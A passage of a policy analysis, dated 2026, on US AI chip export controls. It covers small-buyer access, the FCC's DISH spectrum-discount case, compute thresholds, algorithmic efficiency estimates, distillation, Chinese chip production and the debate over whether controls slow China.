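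Small buyers' access depends as much on how chips are allotted as on how many there are. India allotted 4,096 H100s, more than a tenth of the chips in its pool, to one company, Sarvam AI, to train a national language model. The allotment may have been sensible, since a large model needs a large cluster, but backing a national champion leaves fewer chips for students and small firms.

The European Union gives companies computing time directly. Between December 2024 and October 2025, its supercomputing body, EuroHPC, selected 19 "AI factories", which combine supercomputers with technical support. Startups and other small companies can use them free for research and innovation. A fast track is meant to answer requests for up to 50,000 chip-hours within days. That amount would run 64 chips for about a month and cost $140,000 at $2.80 per chip-hour. It is enough to adapt an existing model or train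 a small one, but not to compete with the leading developers.

These figures date from 2024 and 2025 and mostly measure what governments supplied. The queue can grow even when the number of chips doubles, so a programme is better judged by how long eligible applicants wait and how many never get access.

Subsidies also don't increase the number of chips when supply is short. If a city has 1,000 chips for rent and the government pays 40 per cent of small users' bills, those users can outbid others, but providers can raise prices and keep part of the money. Reserving chips for small users avoids this competition, but the reserved chips may stand idle between projects. A programme could release unused hours to ordinary customers at short notice, as cloud companies do with their own spare machines.

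### How a large company got small-business discounts

American auctions of radio spectrum show what can happen when companies save a lot of money by qualifying as small. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sells licences to use radio frequencies and gives small companies a discount so that the biggest operators don't win everything. In an auction that ended in January 2015, a company with average yearly revenue of $15 million or less could claim 25 per cent off.

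Two such companies, Northstar Wireless and SNR Wireless, made winning bids totalling $13.3 billion. The discount was worth about $3.3 billion. DISH, a satellite television company with revenue in the billions, did not formally control either company, but it held an indirect stake of 85 per cent in each and supplied most of the money.

In August 2015 the FCC refused the discounts. It looked past the formal arrangements at who was financing the companies, what their contracts allowed them to decide, and who would manage their business. It concluded that DISH controlled both companies, so DISH's revenue counted as theirs. The two companies gave up some of the licences and paid full price for the rest. In 2017 an appeals court agreed that DISH controlled them but said the FCC should have given them a chance to change their contracts. They made changes, but the FCC refused the discounts again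 in 2020, and the court upheld that decision in 2022.

The check worked, but in favourable conditions. The companies had disclosed DISH's stake and filed their contracts, and the FCC could examine them before it granted the discounts. Even so, settling who controlled the two companies took seven years. A smuggler's front company would disclose less, and an official reviewing hundreds of small chip orders could not give each one that much attention.

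An agency should decide who controls a chip buyer before the chips ship. The FCC could withhold a discount after its auction, but BIS can't recall a server that has reached Shenzhen. The agency could ask applicants for a small-buyer exemption who is paying, who will use the chips, and whether anyone else can veto the buyer's decisions. It could also compare the order with the buyer's known resources. In the FCC auction, two companies with revenue under $15 million bid billions of dollars, and a new firm that orders its maximum allowance of chips in the first month deserves the same scrutiny.

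Revenue alone would be a poor test of size for AI companies. The FCC's revenue limit would classify a laboratory that earns almost nothing as very small, even if a large cloud company gave it a billion dollars' worth of computing time. An agency could instead count the chips that a buyer and everyone who controls it own or rent. A university spin-off with 16 chips would then qualify as small, but not a subsidiary with 16 chips whose parent has 100,000.

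## How far does control over chips limit what a buyer can build?

A company at the US threshold for remote access can train a good model, but not one of the largest. The threshold is just under 758 H100s. Each chip can perform 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second at its peak. A well-run training job achieves perhaps 40 per cent of that, because the chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other:

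758 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 ≈ 3.0 × 10¹⁷ operations a second

3.0 × 10¹⁷ × 7.776 million seconds (90 days) ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations

Outsiders estimate that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which these chips would need a little over two years to perform. They could repeat DeepSeek-V3's training in roughly four months, but a run of 10²⁶ operations would take them more than ten years. The licence threshold is therefore a serious obstacle for a company that wants to match today's leaders, but much less of one for a company that only needs models like those of 2024.

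The calculation leaves out some factors that would help the company. It assumes that methods haven't improved since GPT-4, and it ignores any chips the company owns at home, rents in the United States or has bought from smugglers. But it also leaves out the experiments that developers run before the final training run, which use up chips.

### Evidence that compute still matters

The compute used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). If that continued until 2030, the largest training runs would use roughly 3,000 times as much compute as now. The companies paying for this growth have a strong incentive to find a cheaper way to stay ahead, so their spending is fair evidence that they haven't found one.

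Chinese companies say they are short of chips. *What is China's Kimi K3 and why is the US so rattled* (Liu, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers two days after launching its Kimi K3 model in July 2026 because demand exceeded its computing capacity. Huawei's head, Eric Xu, has acknowledged that the company can't make enough AI chips even for Chinese customers, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*. Xu's statement is the stronger evidence, because a chipmaker gains little by admitting that it can't fill orders, whereas excess demand makes a startup look good.

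Chinese models also trail American ones. On Epoch AI's capability index, the gap has averaged seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged in April 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. According to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, the UK AI Security Institute found that China's leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, were four to seven months behind the best closed models, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

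The top US and Chinese models can have similar overall scores but differ widely on difficult tasks. Stanford's AI Index found a difference of 2.7 per cent between the two countries' top models, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model, on 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's code. The leading US models, with their safeguards off, exploited 20 of the flaws to take full control of the target, while Kimi K3 did so with none.

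None of these figures shows how much of the gap is due to chips, because American companies also have far more private investment. Epoch AI's series begins after the first chip controls, so it can't show whether the gap was smaller before them.

### The same ability takes less compute each year

Better algorithms and training data keep reducing the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. Estimates of the reduction range from about threefold to sixtyfold a year, partly because they measure different things.

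The low estimates mostly concern older models or only part of training. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. The study found that the pre-training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold reduction each year.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. They then assumed that:

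capability = k × ln(training operations) + b

Here k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the methods. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes within three families of Meta's LLaMA models, each trained with one recipe, and got an average of 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed fell by a factor of:

e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

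The weak point is k, which is based on four models in each family. The LLaMA 2 family alone gives a fourfold reduction, and the LLaMA 3.1 family alone gives a twentyfold reduction.

The highest figure comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each level of ability, the author fitted a line through the models that had set a new record for reaching it with the least compute. On the median line, the compute needed fell sixteenfold a year. Weighting the lines by the author's own judgement gave sixtyfold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews earlier research and gives a best guess of tenfold, which its author admits might change from day to day.

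| Source | What it covers | Yearly reduction | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study cited in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.4 |
| Ho and colleagues | Training of leading models | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| Epoch AI | All training, including later stages | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |
| MIRI | Catching up with earlier models, 2023–2025 | 16-fold or 60-fold; author expects 20-fold next year | 2 to 200 |

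Even the low estimates greatly change the opening calculation. OpenAI released GPT-4 three years and eight months before the remote access rule. If the compute needed to match it fell threefold a year, it would have fallen 56-fold by then, and 758 H100s could train an equivalent model in two weeks instead of two years. If it fell tenfold a year, they could do it in four hours, which is hard to believe. The high rates may apply only to short periods, or to models that learned from the outputs of stronger ones, and not be a pace that every developer can sustain when training from scratch.

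A small buyer may also gain less from new methods than a large one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the modern Transformer design with an older one at several sizes. Epoch AI reports that the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If the advantage keeps growing with scale, restricting a company's chips restricts what it gains from new methods. The experiments were tiny, though, and the paper extrapolates about a hundred-thousandfold to reach the size of real models. Finding new methods also takes chips, as *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) points out, so controls might slow the progress that undermines them.

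How much efficiency improvements weaken chip controls depends on the purpose of the controls. If a government fears AI with a particular ability, such as helping to make a biological weapon, every improvement lets more people build it. If the government wants to stay ahead of a rival, the improvements matter less, because its own companies can use them on more chips.

Efficiency gains also explain how a large shortage of chips can cause only a short delay. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls tenfold a year, a company that waits seven months needs only about a quarter as much as the leader did (10^(7/12) ≈ 3.8). China could therefore be seven months behind with far fewer chips, so a gap of that length doesn't by itself show that the controls have failed.

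### Distant sites and weaker cards

A developer that can't get one large cluster could train across several small ones. Four sites with 757 H100s each could do as much computation as GPT-4's training took in about six and a half months, if communication between the sites didn't slow them down. The US Bureau of Industry and Security might count such sites as linked, but if four separate companies ran them, those companies might not know that their customer was using the sites together.

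Communication is the main difficulty. In the earlier example, a slow link added more than six years to training because the groups of chips exchanged updates after every step. If they exchanged updates every 500 steps, the link would add less than five days. But the groups' copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, so the final model may be worse or need more training. According to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025), reinforcement learning suits this arrangement better than pre-training because it needs fewer updates between machines.

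In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) of MIRI considers distributed training one of the main threats to any limit on training. He suggests capping the memory of unmonitored clusters or having internet providers look for the traffic between sites, but concedes that a skilled developer might disguise that traffic. The threat is still based more on forecasts than on what barred companies have done.

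Chinese companies are already buying weaker cards in large numbers. Tom's Hardware reports that they bought more than a million Nvidia gaming and workstation cards between January and early November 2026, and ordered more than six million of a new workstation card, the RTX Pro 5500. Nvidia could make at most three million of the new cards in 2027, and the buyers may get only 300,000 to 600,000, or 5 to 10 per cent of their orders.

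The RTX Pro 5500, a workstation card, costs about $11,400 and has 84 gigabytes of memory, slightly more than an H100. But the B300 moves data to and from its memory 5.7 times as fast, and the RTX Pro 5500 lacks NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between chips. Such cards are therefore much better suited to running models than to training a large one, and even when running models they mostly do simpler work, such as processing a user's prompt before the model answers. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* argues that the designers of the 2022 controls underestimated what a developer could do with enough weak chips, and calls using them this way inefficient but effective. The size of the orders supports that view, but also suggests that the buyers couldn't get anything better.

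### Copying stronger models

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97 per cent of the original's performance with 3 per cent of the training compute. Chip controls don't prevent distillation, because the stronger model runs on its owner's chips and the customer only needs an account.

US officials and Anthropic have accused Moonshot of distilling American models. Moonshot denies it, and some experts doubt the White House's account, according to Semafor's *It’s time to learn to live with open-source AI*. In *On Kimi K3*, the AI newsletter writer thezvi says he thinks distillation from Anthropic's models clearly contributed to Kimi K3's success but accounts for far from all of it. Distillation can bring a company close to the leader at low cost, but it needs a leader to copy. It may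 also transfer little of a model's ability to do things that its public version refuses to do, which could be one reason Kimi K3 did so badly on the hacking test.

A company can skip most of the training by downloading an open-weight model. Since January 2026, the best of these have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. Like a stolen model, a downloaded one needs few chips to run. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights, at half a byte each, fit in the memory of 18 H100s. Adapting a downloaded model typically takes less than 1 per cent of the compute used in pre-training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). With 758 H100s, a company could adapt a model on the scale of GPT-4 in about eight days.

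Models that anyone can download are the clearest limit on what chip controls can achieve. The controls can delay the first company to develop a capability, but once that company publishes its model's weights, they can't delay other companies from getting the same capability.

### How many chips can China make?

Companies shipped about 2 million AI chips in China in the first half of 2026. Nvidia supplied 678,000 of them (34 per cent), 44 per cent fewer than a year earlier. Huawei's shipments rose from just over 300,000 to 572,000. These figures come from the market research firm IDC, as reported in The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*. Xu claims that Huawei's Ascend chips already outsell Nvidia's in China, but he relies on Huawei's own data and may be counting a later period.

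Tom's Hardware expects Huawei to make 1.6 million chips in 2026, Alibaba and Baidu about a million between them, and Cambricon 300,000. Foreign foundries make about a million of the 3.5 million chips in China's total domestic supply, so the remote access rule's new restrictions on them could cut that supply by more than a quarter.

Unit counts overstate China's progress because Chinese chips are weaker, as Xu himself says. Huawei plans to release the Ascend 970 in 2028 with 288 gigabytes of memory, the same as Nvidia's current B300, and 1.8 times the B300's memory bandwidth. By then Nvidia will presumably have released better chips. However, Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, reports that the training version of the Ascend 960 will arrive nine months ahead of schedule. Huawei also plans to connect up to a million chips, which would compensate for their weakness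 if it could make enough of them and power them.

### Why a fixed threshold ages

Under a fixed threshold, a developer can build a more capable model each year. The table shows how many H100s could do the work that 758 do now, if better methods kept reducing the compute needed.

| Yearly reduction in compute needed | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 253 | 84 | 28 |
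| 10-fold | 76 | 8 | Less than 1 |
| 60-fold | 13 | Less than 1 | Less than 1 |

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes the AI researcher Hooker, who calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". A developer can also stay below a training threshold on purpose. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four methods that the researchers Pistillo and Villalobos identified: adapting a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, enlarging a trained model, and letting a model compute for longer when it answers.

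The simplest remedy is to revise the threshold regularly, which BIS can do without Congress. But the replacement for the AI Diffusion Rule took eighteen months. In that time, the compute needed for a given ability would fall about fivefold on the low estimate, or 32-fold if it falls tenfold a year. Lowering the threshold automatically each year would avoid the delay, but nobody knows the right rate, and within a few years the threshold could be low enough to cover an ordinary office server.

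A government could instead set the threshold as a share of the largest known training run. This suits a policy of keeping a rival behind, because the threshold rises only as fast as the leaders advance. It does little to prevent dangerous abilities, because the permitted runs keep getting more powerful. If the largest runs grew fivefold a year and training methods became three times as efficient, the largest permitted run after a year would match one 15 times the size of today's limit using today's methods. Officials would also need reliable figures for the largest runs, which developers often keep secret.

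Testing the model itself comes closest to measuring what governments care about. A test of hacking skill could flag a small, efficient model and clear a large, harmless one. But officials can only test a model after someone has trained it, when thieves can already copy its weights, and BIS can't make a company in Beijing submit to a test. *Beyond Training* therefore treats thresholds as a first filter for deciding which models need closer attention. That is sensible for domestic regulation, but an export licence still needs a hardware threshold because officials have to decide before the model exists.

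### Limits on running models

Running models takes about four times as much compute as training them, according to a report cited in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, which projects that the ratio will rise. Models that reason at length before answering also become more capable without further training. *Beyond Training* compared existing thresholds for training compute and found that none imposed requirements on running a model.

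The remote access rule avoids this gap because it counts the chips a company can use, whatever it uses them for. Generating one token, roughly three-quarters of a word, takes about two operations per weight. If 758 H100s ran a model with 100 billion weights at 10 per cent of their peak speed, they could produce:

7.5 × 10¹⁶ ÷ (2 × 10¹¹) ≈ 375,000 tokens a second

At 20 words a second each, that would serve about 14,000 people at once. A company limited to those chips could not run a chatbot for hundreds of millions of users, which is presumably why Moonshot is looking for clusters abroad. But the same chips could run 14,000 copies of a program that writes code or helps with AI research. Barnett worries most about models that can automate AI research, because they could find better methods without a large training run. He adds that making a model dangerous by running it for longer might take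 so many chips that only a monitored cluster would have enough.

### Do the controls slow China or build up its chip industry?

BIS says the remote access rule will make it harder for companies from restricted countries to train advanced models. Supporters of the controls point to the shortages and the American lead on difficult tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* argues against selling H200s to China because the sales give it high-end chips it could not otherwise get and help it develop better models.

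Jensen Huang of Nvidia argues that the controls gave China's $50 billion AI chip market to Huawei, so sales there now pay for Huawei's research instead of Nvidia's. According to CSIS, Huawei had already surprised Washington in September 2023 with a phone containing a 7-nanometre processor, more advanced than the controls were meant to allow. A month later, Rhodium Group's *All In* described the tightened controls as a bet that time and innovation were on America's side, even as China tried to replace American technology faster.

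Huang's account leaves out Beijing's part in Nvidia's decline. When Washington allowed H200 sales, Chinese officials held back most of the purchases, and Nvidia's small deliveries brought in less than 1 per cent of its data-centre revenue, according to ServerNews. A government that limits imports when they are available would probably have supported Huawei even without the earlier American bans. But those bans gave Beijing a strong reason to distrust foreign supply, and lifting them may not restore that trust.

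Both sides could be right about different periods, because the controls may leave Chinese developers short of chips for several years while giving Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei guaranteed customers and a reason to expand. People who expect the most important advances in AI before 2030 will highly value the delay this shortage causes, while those who expect a competition lasting decades have more reason to worry about Huawei's growth.

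Data on Chinese chip output would help settle the dispute if it measured total computing power instead of the number of chips and separated chips made in China from those made abroad. If output grew no faster than before October 2022, the claim that controls speed up the industry would look weak. Fast growth would be harder to interpret, because demand for AI chips has also risen sharply in countries that face no controls.

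The February 2027 deadline for existing rentals offers another test. If overseas chips matter as much as supporters believe, the companies that lose them should fall further behind American developers during the following year, while Chinese companies that mainly use domestic chips should be less affected. The test will work only if BIS refuses licences and the companies don't replace the lost chips with smuggled ones.

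The claim about lost markets needs evidence of what buyers would choose if both governments let them. The orders for six million RTX Pro 5500s suggest that many Chinese companies still prefer Nvidia, partly because so much of their software depends on it. Sales outside China would be better evidence, since Beijing can't steer those buyers in the same way. Huawei currently supplies only a few foreign customers and plans no expansion abroad while it is short of chips. If it began to beat Nvidia to large contracts in countries where both could sell freely, Huang's warning would be much more convincing.
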